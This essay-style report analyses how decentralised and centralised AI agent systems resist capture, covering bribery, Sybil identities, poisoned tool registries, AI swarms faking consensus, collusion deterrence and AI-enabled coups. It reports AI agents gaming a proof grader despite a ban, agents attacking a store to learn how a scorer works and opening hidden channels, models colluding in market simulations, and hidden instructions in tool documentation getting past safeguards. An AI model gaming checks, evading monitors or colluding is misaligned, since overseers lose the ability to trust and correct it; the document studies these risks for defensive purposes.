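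AI agents can conspire this way while knowing little about one another, because they need only read the contract and trust the network to run it. Agents that cooperate by reading each other's code, by contrast, have to be sure which program will act. Any network that lets agents make binding conditional promises, which would be useful for ordinary trade, also lets them assemble a coalition safely.

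### Bribery

A briber can create a coalition among participants who had no wish to attack. In 2015, Buterin described a scheme, which he credited to the computer scientist Andrew Miller, in which the briber may end up paying nothing. Suppose voters receive 10 if they vote with the majority and nothing otherwise, which is meant to reward honest reporting. The briber promises 11 to anyone who votes for a false answer, but only if the false answer loses:

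| A voter's choice | If most others vote honestly | If most others vote falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 10 | 0 |
| False answer | 11, from the briber | 10, from the network |

A voter earns more by voting falsely, whichever answer wins. If all the voters see this, the false answer wins and the briber owes them nothing. The briber must first convince them that it could pay if the false answer lost. With 100 voters, it might then owe 11 each to as many as 49 of them, so it could lock 539 in a smart contract and take the money back once the false answer wins.

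Deposits make bribery more expensive, because the bribe has to cover what the voter would lose. Chung and Liu-Zhang cite work by Kannan and Deb, who put the cost at no less than a third of the total stake. With $30 billion staked, that is at least $10 billion. The estimate depends on the network carrying out the penalties, which a large enough coalition could prevent.

Buterin returned to the problem in a 2019 essay on collusion, arguing that one vote per person doesn't solve it because people can sell their votes. One of his remedies was to make it impossible for voters to prove how they voted, so that a briber can't tell whether they voted as agreed. Secret ballots in political elections work the same way. This protection is weaker for AI agents if the briber can inspect an agent's records or run a copy of the agent. Secrecy also hides votes from honest observers looking for collusion.

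### Concentration in Bittensor

Bittensor, a running AI network, also weights votes by stake and faces these risks. Lui and Sun found that in many of its subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake. In such a subnet with 1,000 wallets, a briber would have to win over the owners of fewer than ten. There could be even fewer owners than wallets, since one person may own several.

Lui and Sun found that rewards were also concentrated and depended much more on stake than on the quality of the work. This matters for security because the network pays rewards in the same tokens that carry votes. If every validator earns in exact proportion to its stake and keeps its earnings, the leaders' shares stay the same. Those shares grow if the leaders earn more than proportionally, or if smaller participants sell tokens to cover costs. Either way, the network does not reliably correct an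 early imbalance.

The proposed remedy was to cap the stake that counts for any one wallet at the 88th percentile, so that a majority would need more wallets. However, this would bring back the Sybil problem. If the cap were 10 tokens, someone with 100 tokens in one wallet would have a weight of 10, but could recover the full 100 by splitting the tokens among ten wallets. A cap therefore works only if the network can tell which wallets belong to the same owner, which requires the kind of identity check it was built to avoid.

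The subnets also had many nominal members. When a few owners control the vote, protocols that tolerate dishonesty in up to a third of it may still be unsafe, because one or two of those owners may hold more than a third.

### Reputation records and tool registries

A rogue participant may not need votes if it can control something that other participants rely on, such as a shared record of past dealings that agents use to decide which strangers to trust. Reid and colleagues describe how a single agent could register several identities, have them report successful dealings with one another, and so appear to be a popular supplier. If 500 fake customers praise it, it will look better than an honest rival with 20 real ones.

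Linking each identity to a verified owner would reduce the 500 endorsements to one. It would not change how language models summarise what others have said. Reid and colleagues report that the models give praise more weight than criticism in these summaries, so bad behaviour may not show up clearly enough. They know of no reputation system in use that both resists false identities and gives participants a reason to report bad experiences.

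An agent with a good reputation can also stay ahead of a newcomer who now does better work, because its high score attracts more customers, whose reports raise the score further. Wealth may build up in the same way if capable agents win better deals and spend the proceeds on more computing power. These leads can grow without anyone breaking a rule, so a system that checks only for fraud would miss them.

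Tool registries, the public directories where agents find software to use, are an even more direct route to influence. Suppose 40 of 100 agents rely on the same tool to look up prices. Whoever controls the tool can mislead all 40 without holding any votes, and that is more than the 33 liars the network tolerates. The agents' owners may be exposed even if they have checked their own agents carefully.

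AI agents now write many of the tools they use. Reid and colleagues cite a study of tools that connect agents to outside services, in which the share showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. They also cite experiments in which false tool descriptions were highly effective at manipulating agents. In other experiments they cite, hostile instructions hidden in the documentation of agents' "skills" got past safeguards in four widely used systems.

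The evidence for these component attacks is much better than for full capture. Reid and colleagues state that nobody has yet observed agents capturing shared infrastructure at scale. In the closest case, OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts in a software store in July 2026. One company owned that store and could shut them out, whereas an open registry may have no owner with that power.

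Publishers can sign their tools so that users can detect tampering, but a signature shows only who published a tool, so it won't help if the publisher is the attacker. Registries can withdraw bad tools, and agents can treat whatever a tool returns as information and ignore any instructions in it.

### False consensus among people

Fake majorities can fool people too. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) warns of groups of AI agents that pose as thousands of separate people. A person or government sets the aim, and the agents tailor messages to each community, test which messages work and maintain their false identities for long periods.

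The main danger they describe is synthetic consensus. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. Suppose 1,000 real users split 600 to 400 on a question. If 300 false users join the smaller side, it appears to lead 700 to 600. No real user has changed their vote, but some of the 600 may now think they are in the minority and give way or fall silent.

Crowds also make good judgements only when their members judge independently. A thousand accounts run by one operator provide one opinion, however varied their wording. Schroeder and colleagues add that developers may later train models on the fake conversations between these accounts. Any falsehood in them could then reach many AI agents at once, including agents whose owners never encountered the accounts.

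Schroeder and colleagues warn about such swarms and propose responses, but they don't measure the effect of any swarm. Past influence campaigns have had mixed results. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large campaign on Twitter in 2016, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to its material, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the campaign's reliance on human labour and its clumsy messages, both of which language models would replace. They cite laboratory studies in which language models changed firmly held beliefs. It is uncertain whether this would carry over to a busy social network, where opponents can run their own swarms.

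They recommend that platforms continuously monitor for suspicious coordination, test their detectors against simulated swarms and let users filter out doubtful accounts. They also propose ways to verify where content comes from and an international observatory backed by the United Nations to investigate incidents.

Detection is difficult because a good swarm avoids the repetition that exposed older bots. Detectors would also flag some real users by mistake. Suppose 10,000 of a platform's million accounts are false, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine users. It would flag 9,000 false accounts and 9,900 genuine ones, so banning every flagged account would remove more real users than false ones. An operator could exploit this by making its agents resemble the community it wanted to silence.

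## Monitoring, reporting and penalties

Monitors can be useful without catching every rogue participant. A participant may obey the rules even when it would probably escape notice, provided that it would lose enough if caught. The less likely detection is, the larger that loss has to be.

### How large a penalty must be

Suppose an agent can gain G by breaking a rule, and the chance of detection is p. If monitors catch the agent, it gives up the gain and pays a penalty S. On average it gains (1 − p)G and loses pS, so it does better by obeying if

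pS > (1 − p)G, or S > G(1 − p)/p.

With a gain of 100 and a 10% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 900. At 50%, it must exceed only 100. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, use a slightly stricter condition, pS ≥ G, which applies if the agent keeps its gain even after detection:

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the agent loses its gain | Penalty needed if it keeps its gain |
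|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 900 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 100 | 200 |
| 90% | 11 | 111 |

The condition doesn't account for agents' attempts to lower the chance of detection. Suppose the penalty is 150. At a 50% chance of detection, an agent that breaks the rule loses 25 on average, so it obeys. At 10%, it gains 75 on average, so a way to cut the chance from 50% to 10% is worth up to 75 to it. OpenAI's agents behaved somewhat like this in July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer they expected to face would work.

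In an open network, an agent can also escape a penalty by abandoning its identity and returning under a new name. It then loses at most its deposit and the value of its old reputation. If the gain is 100, the deposit is 200 and the reputation is worthless, the penalty deters the agent only if the chance of detection is above one third. The network could demand a deposit of 900 instead, but this would exclude honest participants who can't afford it. If the network knows who owns the agent, a court can take more than the deposit.

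### Rewards for the first to report

When a group of agents breaks the rules together, each member can give evidence against the others, a weakness that a single agent lacks. Suppose five agents can each gain 100 from a secret agreement, each has deposited 300, and the chance of detection is 10%. Each agent's expected gain from taking part is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60, so the deposits alone don't deter them.

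Now suppose the first member to prove the agreement keeps its own deposit and receives the other four. It gains 1,200 by reporting, and a member that waits may lose its own 300 if another reports first. Deposits of just over 25 each would also work, because the other four would still total more than the gain of 100. Without the reward, each deposit would have to exceed 900.

Competition authorities use the same idea when they offer immunity to the first company that confesses. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) calls the result a "race to confess". In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for a long-running cartel. MAN avoided its entire fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

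A one-off reward may be too small if collusion continues for a long time. If the agreement earns each member 100 per round, and each values the next round's profit at 95% of this round's, staying in an undetected ring is worth 2,000, which is more than the 1,200 for reporting. The reporter may also lose future business if the others identify it.

Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee to protect sellers from such retaliation. A platform guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but pays only if the others cut theirs to punish it. Since retaliation would no longer reduce that seller's revenue, the threat of it cannot sustain the cartel. In theory, the sellers then compete from the start, and the platform never has to pay.

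Agents could also abuse rewards by taking turns to collude and report. A single owner gains nothing from this if the reward comes only from the ring's own deposits, because an owner of all five agents would lose four deposits and receive the same four back. The owner could profit if the reward came from outside funds.

### Adapting human measures to AI agents

Idowu and colleagues sort the measures that people use against collusion into five groups and suggest a version of each for AI agents:

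| Measure | Human example | Version for AI agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines and bans from public contracts | Lower rewards, fewer tools, exclusion | Finding out who is responsible |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first to confess | Immunity or a bounty for the first agent to report | False reports and evidence that nobody can check |
| Monitoring and auditing | Statistical checks on bids in electricity markets | Records of messages, actions and memory, with random audits | Telling collusion from coincidence |
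| Market design | Sealed bids | Delayed information and changing partners | Harm to useful cooperation |
| Governance | Independent observers at procurement meetings | Outside audits, gradual release and a human-controlled shutdown | Too many interactions for people to review |

Responsibility for collusion is harder to assign among AI agents than in a human cartel, where investigators can trace a decision to particular people. Collusion may emerge from training without anyone intending it. Responsibility could lie with the company that built the model, the one that adapted it, the one that deployed it or the platform where the agents met. Penalising the owner regardless of the cause would avoid this question, but might punish owners for behaviour they neither intended nor could have foreseen.

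Developers can evade penalties by changing a model's identity. If a platform bans "Model A", its developer can alter 1% of it and release "Model A.1". Nobody has agreed how much a model must change before it counts as a new one. Penalties for repeat offenders also require a lasting identity, which can conflict with Idowu and colleagues' suggestion to give agents changing pseudonyms so that they can't form lasting partnerships. A platform could do both by hiding agents' identities from each other while keeping its own record of them, although this would give the platform more power.

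The boundary between collusion and useful cooperation is often unclear. Two sellers may raise prices together because they have colluded, because their costs rose, or because they run on the same model. Auditors can replay the episode without the agents' messages to see whether the prices still move together. If the prices do, the messages weren't the cause, but the sellers may still be colluding tacitly. To tell, auditors would need to know what competitive behaviour looks like, and new kinds of market may offer no example to compare with.

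Sanctions can work well when a designer controls the agents' training. Idowu and colleagues cite an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs lost reward for charging more than the market average. As the penalty grew, collusion fell almost to zero. In an open market, however, each agent's owner controls its training, and an owner that profits from high prices has little reason to add the penalty.

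### Deposits and rewards among robots

In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested deposits and rewards for embodied agents (AI agents that control machines such as robots). Each agent pays an "honesty deposit" on joining. An agent that reports collusion pays a second deposit, which it loses if the report is false. The first agent to make a valid report receives the other colluders' deposits. A cryptographic signature shows that the report came from a member of the group without revealing which one.

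The main simulation had ten agents, a reward of 100 for each task and deposits of 1,000. Liu and colleagues chose two to five agents to collude and ran each arrangement 1,000 times. Without collusion, the agents completed 70.5% of tasks. When colluders reserved tasks for one another, the completion rate rose to between 71.7% and 73.5%, so a manager who looked only at output would have thought the system was improving. When colluders physically blocked the others, the rate ranged from 62.3% to 72.3%. A valid report returned the rate to about 70.5% in every case.

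In those runs, the researchers decided which agents would collude and report. In other runs, they let language models choose. With no deposit, the models always colluded. At the least random setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding once the deposit reached 1,000, and DeepSeek-V3.2 stopped at 2,000. At the most random setting, it took a deposit of 3,000 to 4,000 to bring collusion close to zero across all the models.

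Removing parts of the scheme made it less effective. With deposits of 1,000, removing reporters' anonymity raised DeepSeek's collusion rate from 63% to 85%. With deposits of 500, removing the reward raised ChatGPT-5.4's rate from 53% to 67%. These results suggest that anonymity and rewards both help deter collusion, though the models responded very differently to the same incentives.

The theoretical guarantee is less secure than the simulation suggests. Liu and colleagues calculate that the deposit must be at least half the number of tasks multiplied by the profit on each, to cover the case where two colluders take all the work. With 1,000 tasks, a deposit of 1,000 is enough only if the profit per task is 2 or less. The reward per task was 100, so the deposits probably worked because the colluders gained far less than the worst case allows.

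Their argument about false reports also has a gap. They say a large enough deposit makes lying unprofitable, but the reward grows with the deposit. Suppose an agent falsely accuses four others, every deposit is D, and the manager wrongly believes the report with probability q. The agent expects to gain

4Dq − D(1 − q) = D(5q − 1).

Lying is therefore profitable whenever q is above 20%, however large the deposit is. Accusing nine agents lowers the threshold to 10%. The scheme depends on accurate verification. The simulation barely tested this, because the manager accepted the one true report and rejected both false ones in nearly every run.

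Liu and colleagues also compare their scheme with two defences that detect attacks as they happen. They put their own scheme's accuracy at 100% of normal, but they assume that incentives stop every attack before it begins, so this figure doesn't show how the system would perform under attack.

A small test with real machines showed that agents can readily collude. Two robot arms competed to pick up blocks while a robot car patrolled nearby. One arm offered the car a share of its profit if it would block the other, and the car started an auction between the two arms. After the researchers introduced the reporting scheme, the agents refused to collude, and several looked for chances to report collusion.

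The scheme applies only to agents that respond to money. It does not reward reports made after the damage has begun. This stops agents from profiting first and informing later, but it also removes the incentive to do what MAN did and expose an established cartel.

Even if conspirators can't identify the reporter, they may be able to remove the incentive to report by posting extra deposits that they all lose if anyone is punished, as in Chung and Liu-Zhang's plan. With five conspirators and honesty deposits of 300, an extra deposit of just over 1,200 each would outweigh the reward.

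### A written ban and an enforced rule

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared telling agents not to collude with penalising them when they appeared to do so. Two AI firms repeatedly chose how much of two products to make in a Cournot market, where firms set quantities instead of prices, and prices fall as total output rises. The firms could collude by each concentrating on one product and leaving the other to its rival.

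The researchers tested three single-model pairs and three mixed pairs, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Firms had either no rules on collusion, a written ban in their instructions, or a public set of rules enforced by software. Under the enforced rules, a detector checked market shares and output for signs of collusion, and a separate program imposed penalties. These started with a warning, rose to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and ended with suspension. Firms could earn back their good standing.

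There were 90 runs under each arrangement. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 by how far each market departed from the competitive outcome:

| Arrangement | Average score | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.1 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.0 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Enforced rules | 1.8 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban had almost no effect overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual model. But we can't tell how much of the reduction came from the fines and how much from the notices firms received every round about their status.

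The rules corrected firms more than they deterred them from the start. Software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and took action in 81 of the 90 runs. The deterrence condition suggests why a first fine might not be enough. Even if detection is certain, a 35% fine makes collusion unprofitable only if collusion raises profit by less than 54%. If the chance of detection is 50%, the limit is 21%.

The detector used much the same measures that the researchers used to score collusion. A firm that learned to keep its market share and specialisation within the permitted range would therefore appear competitive to the detector and in the researchers' scores, even if it kept prices high in another way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to exploit fixed thresholds. They also tested only two firms at a time, and the firms did not communicate directly.

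### Cheating in DeepMind's research swarm

In a Google DeepMind study published in September 2026, researchers told agents not to cheat, but nobody enforced the ban. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers had set out to study how agents would collaborate, not whether they would cheat. They asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

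The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library, to which the system added every proof that passed an automatic grader. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt would receive no credit. In the first 57 minutes, they solved 37 problems legitimately. One agent then found a flaw in the grader. Over the next 27 minutes, a method for exploiting it spread through the library and private messages, and agents used it to claim solutions to the remaining 34.

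Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, gives the researchers' division of the swarm:

| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the ban |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat and objected |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on real proofs until no problems remained |

The agents that had switched to cheating had seen false proofs enter the library without consequence, and one concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Each problem also closed as soon as the grader accepted an answer, so honest agents kept losing problems to cheating agents that had done far less work.

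Even an enforced warning might have failed. Refusing credit for a false proof removes the gain but adds no penalty, so S in the deterrence condition is zero. An agent that can't solve a problem honestly then loses only a little effort by trying to cheat.

The whistleblowers did much of what a monitor should do. Prover-beta audited the library, warned three other agents privately and wrote in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until integrity returned. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw, declined to use it, warned everyone on the public board and then quit. Prover-phi guessed that the exercise was a test of alignment and demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed technical fixes.

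None of this stopped the cheating. The agents could not formally dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. They could complain to the organisers, but nobody read the complaints until the run was over. Even an organiser who checked every hour might have seen them only after the last problem was gone.

None of OpenAI's roughly 1,200 agents alerted a person during the Hugging Face attack, whereas 24% of DeepMind's agents objected to the cheating. However, DeepMind's agents worked under an explicit ban on cheating and had an official place to complain, and the cheats were taking problems that other agents wanted to solve. Most of the OpenAI agents that found the message board were already looking for ways to cheat. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs at DeepMind, but 24% is still a poor estimate of how often agents would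 report wrongdoing elsewhere.

### Ostrom's principles and open channels

The DeepMind researchers treat the shared library as a commons, a resource that many participants use and any of them can spoil. They draw on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage such resources. Her *Beyond Markets and States* (2009) reports that people take less from a shared resource when they can talk to one another, even if their promises aren't binding. Large studies of forests and of irrigation in Nepal also challenged the assumption that governments always protect resources better than the people who use them.

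Ostrom identified eight features of institutions that had lasted. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists several that DeepMind's swarm lacked: rules that most of the people affected can help to change, benefits in proportion to costs, and penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. The swarm's monitors were themselves users, which is another of the eight features, but they had no power to act on what they found.

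Graduated sanctions start small and rise with each offence. They work better than permanent punishment when the monitor makes mistakes because, as *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) explains, the first light penalties serve as warnings. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags an honest agent in 2% of rounds. If one flag means permanent exclusion, 64% of honest agents will be excluded within 50 rounds, compared with 8% if exclusion takes three flags. A cheat that the monitor catches half the time would still be excluded after six rounds on average.

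Leniency towards first offenders is risky when agents can easily create new identities, because an agent can return under a new name after every warning. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes rules for a knowledge base that AI agents write together, limits this risk by giving newcomers little influence. It also addresses agents that keep no memory between tasks and so can't learn from past penalties. Restricting how often these agents act still contains the harm, and a public record of penalties can alert their owners.

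Some evidence suggests that AI agents can govern themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a simulated fishery and voted on rules that software then carried out. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the rate at which all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to support everyone. A community may therefore lose the benefit of making its own rules when its members have the most reason to fight.

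The DeepMind researchers also argue for giving agents open channels that people can monitor. The Indian Express reports their view that agents without a legitimate channel will create a hidden one, as OpenAI's agents did. The channels that spread the cheating method also let the whistleblowers find the false proofs and warn others. But every agent in the study had open channels, so the results can't show whether a swarm without them would have cheated less.

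Open channels are more dangerous in a market, where sellers can use them to agree on prices and detect anyone who cheats. Idowu and colleagues therefore recommend restricting communication in markets, although they note that restrictions can also make collusion harder to report. The two recommendations are compatible if competitors can't see one another's prices or messages but an overseer can. Agents working together on mathematics have less need for such secrecy.

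### Whether an enforcer brings back a centre

Someone has to judge reports, hold deposits and impose penalties, and whoever does so may end up with final control. Liu and colleagues assume that this manager is honest, because a dishonest one could compromise the system without the agents' help. Replacing the manager with AI doesn't remove the problem, since Idowu and colleagues warn that AI overseers might collude with the agents they watch and would therefore need overseers of their own.

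One reply is to limit what the enforcer can decide. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues publish the rules before the market opens, separate detection from enforcement, and allow only the penalties that the rules list. The software records every action in a log that nobody can alter. Participants can then see whether the enforcer has broken the rules, but they still need a way to stop it. Whoever writes the rules also has considerable power, and in the experiment the researchers wrote them.

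Ostrom recommends making monitors accountable to the users, or letting the users do the monitoring. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) includes two related principles: outside authorities should respect users' right to govern themselves, and large systems should have several layers of governance. Several monitors are harder to corrupt than one if they are independent. If each has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three of five are corrupt is below 1%. If all five run on one model and fail together, that chance is still 10%.

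An enforcer is also less dangerous if it has little to seize. To deter a gain of 100 with a 10% chance of detection and no rewards for reporting, it must hold a deposit of just over 900 from each participant, or about 900,000 from 1,000 participants. Raising the chance of detection to 50% cuts the total to about 100,000. But the enforcer then has to see much more of what participants do, which gives it another kind of power.

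The objection is strongest where participants can't leave or replace the enforcer. Users of an open network may be able to fork it and appoint a new enforcer, so the original one doesn't have final control over them. States and the largest AI developers are harder to restrain, because deposits and fines mean little to a participant that can refuse to pay. Punishing such a participant takes an enforcer at least as strong as it is. The enforcer could be a coalition, which might break up, or a single body such as the unchallengeable "nightwatchman" that Clark describes. The other participants could not remove such a body if it went wrong.

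## Whether a centralised system is more stable

An authority that nobody can remove is stable however badly it governs, so central control could be more stable than decentralisation and still be worse for the people who live under it. Central control could also be unstable, because the authority's own staff or AI systems may be able to seize power.

### The case for one authority

An enforcer above the participants would remove the first premise of the argument for instability. Suppose agents A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and a central enforcer has a power of 13. The enforcer can defeat all three agents together, so no pair gains by attacking the third. It can also hold the agents to their promises, which would let a weak agent make concessions to a stronger one in return for peace without fearing a later attack. However, the agents would then all have a commitment problem with the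 enforcer, which is strong enough to remove them.

A single authority can also correct mistakes without waiting for others to agree. OpenAI could close its agents' message boards because it owned the store they used, whereas the objectors in Google DeepMind's swarm had no power to reject a false proof. Ownership doesn't guarantee a quick response, though, since OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after finding the first board.

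An authority with nobody to race against could spend as long as it needed on safety. This is probably the best argument for central control, because an arms race can push even participants that don't want to dominate into taking risks.

However, the race may be most dangerous while somebody is trying to establish that authority. Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a book chapter on AI and cooperation, argues that if a state expects a rival's AI to take over the world soon, it has reason to attack first. That expectation could start a war even if such an AI were impossible to build. Suppose a state values its present position at 10, a war that stops its rival at 4, and life under the rival at 0. It does better by attacking if it thinks the chance of a takeover is above 60%.

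States could avoid this by agreeing to create a joint authority, but each would have to trust that no other member would later control it. The case for central control is therefore stronger if a central authority already exists than if someone still has to build one.

### Seizure by insiders

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a think-tank report, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. Today, even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can ignore orders and workers can strike. A leader who replaced these people with obedient AI systems would no longer need their support.

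Suppose a coup needs 20 military commanders, each of whom would obey an illegal order with 80% probability. If they decide independently, all 20 obey only about 1% of the time. If copies of one model command all 20 units and make the same decision, they all obey 80% of the time.

The loyalty could also be secret. Forethought describes a chief executive who orders an AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models pass it on to the models they design, some of which eventually run military equipment. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide a goal until they can act on it. A few insiders might also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, break into military computers or plan a coup.

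Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher when only one project is developing the most advanced AI. Having several projects doesn't remove the risk, because a company's leaders or senior officials could still exploit their position. Coups have also sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions, when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. Buying military AI from five suppliers would therefore offer little protection if one supplier's systems could seize the capital while the others did nothing.

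These scenarios require AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and hacking. An AI's loyalty, hidden or open, also matters much less until governments and armies rely heavily on AI. Forethought thinks countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early enough.

A coup changes who controls a centralised system but leaves the system centralised. The yearly risk of a coup therefore compounds, as the yearly risk of capture does in a decentralised system, unless somebody gains enough control to prevent further coups. Forethought warns that coup leaders might use AI to do this and stay in power indefinitely, in which case a centralised system could become fully stable only after the wrong people had taken it over.

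Forethought advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to protect any such project against coups. Auditors would look for secret loyalties, several independent groups would have access to the same capabilities, and no single person would direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while seizing power. The protections work best when people outside the leader's control can see a violation and act on it, so even a centralised project needs some decentralisation to be safe.

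### Errors that nobody can check

A central checker makes a group more reliable only if it can detect the group's errors. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a formula for this. Suppose n agents each do part of a task, each makes an error with probability p, and the centre catches a share d of the errors. If the errors are independent and a single uncaught error spoils the result, the chance of failure is

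1 − (1 − p(1 − d))<sup>n</sup>.

With ten agents that each make an error 5% of the time, the results are:

| Share of errors that the centre catches | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 5% |

The formula leaves out the centre's mistakes. If the centre catches 90% of the agents' errors but independently ruins 5% of the tasks through its own errors, the chance of failure rises from 5% to almost 10%. Since nobody checks the centre, better checking of the agents could never bring the chance of failure below 5%.

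The centre may also miss the errors that matter most. If it runs on the same model as the agents, it might catch most of their careless slips but none of the mistakes that come from their shared training. A second checker with different training would help, but someone would have to decide which checker to believe when they disagreed. If the centre always decides, the second checker can warn of errors but can't correct them.

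### How many aligned systems people would need

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that people would be safer with several superintelligent systems than with one. In their example, each system has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of living under an aligned ruler. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can advocate for humanity.

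The expected share of aligned systems is 10% in both cases, but a single system leaves people with either everything or nothing. Whether a population is safer depends on how many of its members have to be aligned to protect people. If the systems are independent, the chances of having enough are:

| Aligned systems needed | With 1 system | With 10 systems | With 100 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10% | 65% | Over 99.99% |
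| At least a tenth | 10% | 65% | 55% |
| At least a fifth | 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
| At least three-tenths | 10% | 7% | Almost 0 |
| A majority | 10% | 0.015% | Almost 0 |

Ten systems are safer than one if two aligned systems out of ten can protect people, but more dangerous if it takes three. With 100 systems, the result depends even more on how many must be aligned. People are almost certainly safe if one is enough, and almost certainly not safe if it takes 20.

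Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think an aligned minority might be enough to protect people, mainly because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. Suppose aligned systems hold 10% of all power and two hostile rivals hold 45% each. The aligned systems can decide which rival wins, so they can demand people's safety in return for their help. If the rivals hold 60% and 30% instead, the aligned systems can't change the outcome. Even in the first case, the winner may break its promise once it no longer needs them.

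A minority that only has to expose a plot, as in Drexler's proposal, could be much smaller. But exposing a plot would help only while people still had the power to respond. The argument for many systems is therefore more convincing before humans lose control of AI systems than afterwards, when Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the surviving systems to shape the future more or less by themselves.

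The table also assumes that the systems' chances of being aligned are independent. If a shared training method made all ten succeed or fail together, they would be no safer than one.

An arms race could also lower each system's chance of being aligned. If one aligned system is enough, ten systems remain safer than a single carefully built one unless racing cuts each system's chance from 10% to about 1%. If people need two aligned systems, a cut to about 5.5% removes the advantage, so a race that halved developers' success at alignment could make the single system safer.

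### The danger of persistent conflict

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry that in a world of many AI systems, the systems may keep fighting each other. People could then become a "civilian casualty" even if many of the systems were aligned.

Suppose one aligned system in ten is enough to protect people in peacetime, but not if a long war breaks out. Ten systems are still safer than one if the total chance of such a war is below about 85%. That total grows over time, because rival systems have to avoid war every year. If the chance of war is 2% a year, the chance that people have an aligned protector and have avoided war falls below 10% after 93 years. If they need two aligned systems, it falls below 10% after 49 years.

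By contrast, a world with one ruling system might have to gamble on alignment only once. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that if lasting conflict is likely enough, people might do better to accept that gamble. Their preference for many systems therefore depends on conflict being rare or declining. The comparison also favours the single system by assuming that its values never change and that no insider ever takes control of it.

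### What experiments have compared

Several studies have compared centralised and decentralised groups of AI agents, mostly by how well they complete tasks. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six multi-agent systems. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle errors or inserted errors into its messages. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and had to write code, solve mathematical problems, translate text and judge answers.

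With a faulty agent, performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat systems, where agents talk as equals, and 23.7% in chains that pass work in one direction. Huang and colleagues think the hierarchies did best because the agent at the top could compare several answers, but they never made that agent faulty. If each agent in a four-agent hierarchy were equally likely to be the faulty one, the hierarchy would do worse than a flat system if a faulty top agent reduced performance by more than 25.5%. The systems also differed in size, and one flat system had only two agents, so a single faulty agent made up half the group.

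The ranking reversed when the faults were in the messages between agents. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, dropped, delayed or altered messages while agents worked on 100 tasks. Flat groups succeeded in 53.0% of the runs with a fault, compared with 3.2% for hierarchies and 3.3% for chains. In the flat groups, evidence reached the agent that made the final decision by two routes, so it could still arrive if one failed. In a hierarchy, it reached the supervisor by only one.

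Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment affected the step that the second route protected, so the overall gap partly reflects the choice of faults. When a message went missing at an earlier step, the three arrangements did about equally well. Even in the flat groups, one agent made the final decision. The experiment is therefore better evidence for backup routes than for decentralised control, and a hierarchy could have backup routes as well.

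Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of group. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, and matched the computing budgets:

| Arrangement | Error amplification | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent agents that never communicate | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised agents that debate as equals | 7.8 | 47.7% |
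| Centralised agents under one coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% |
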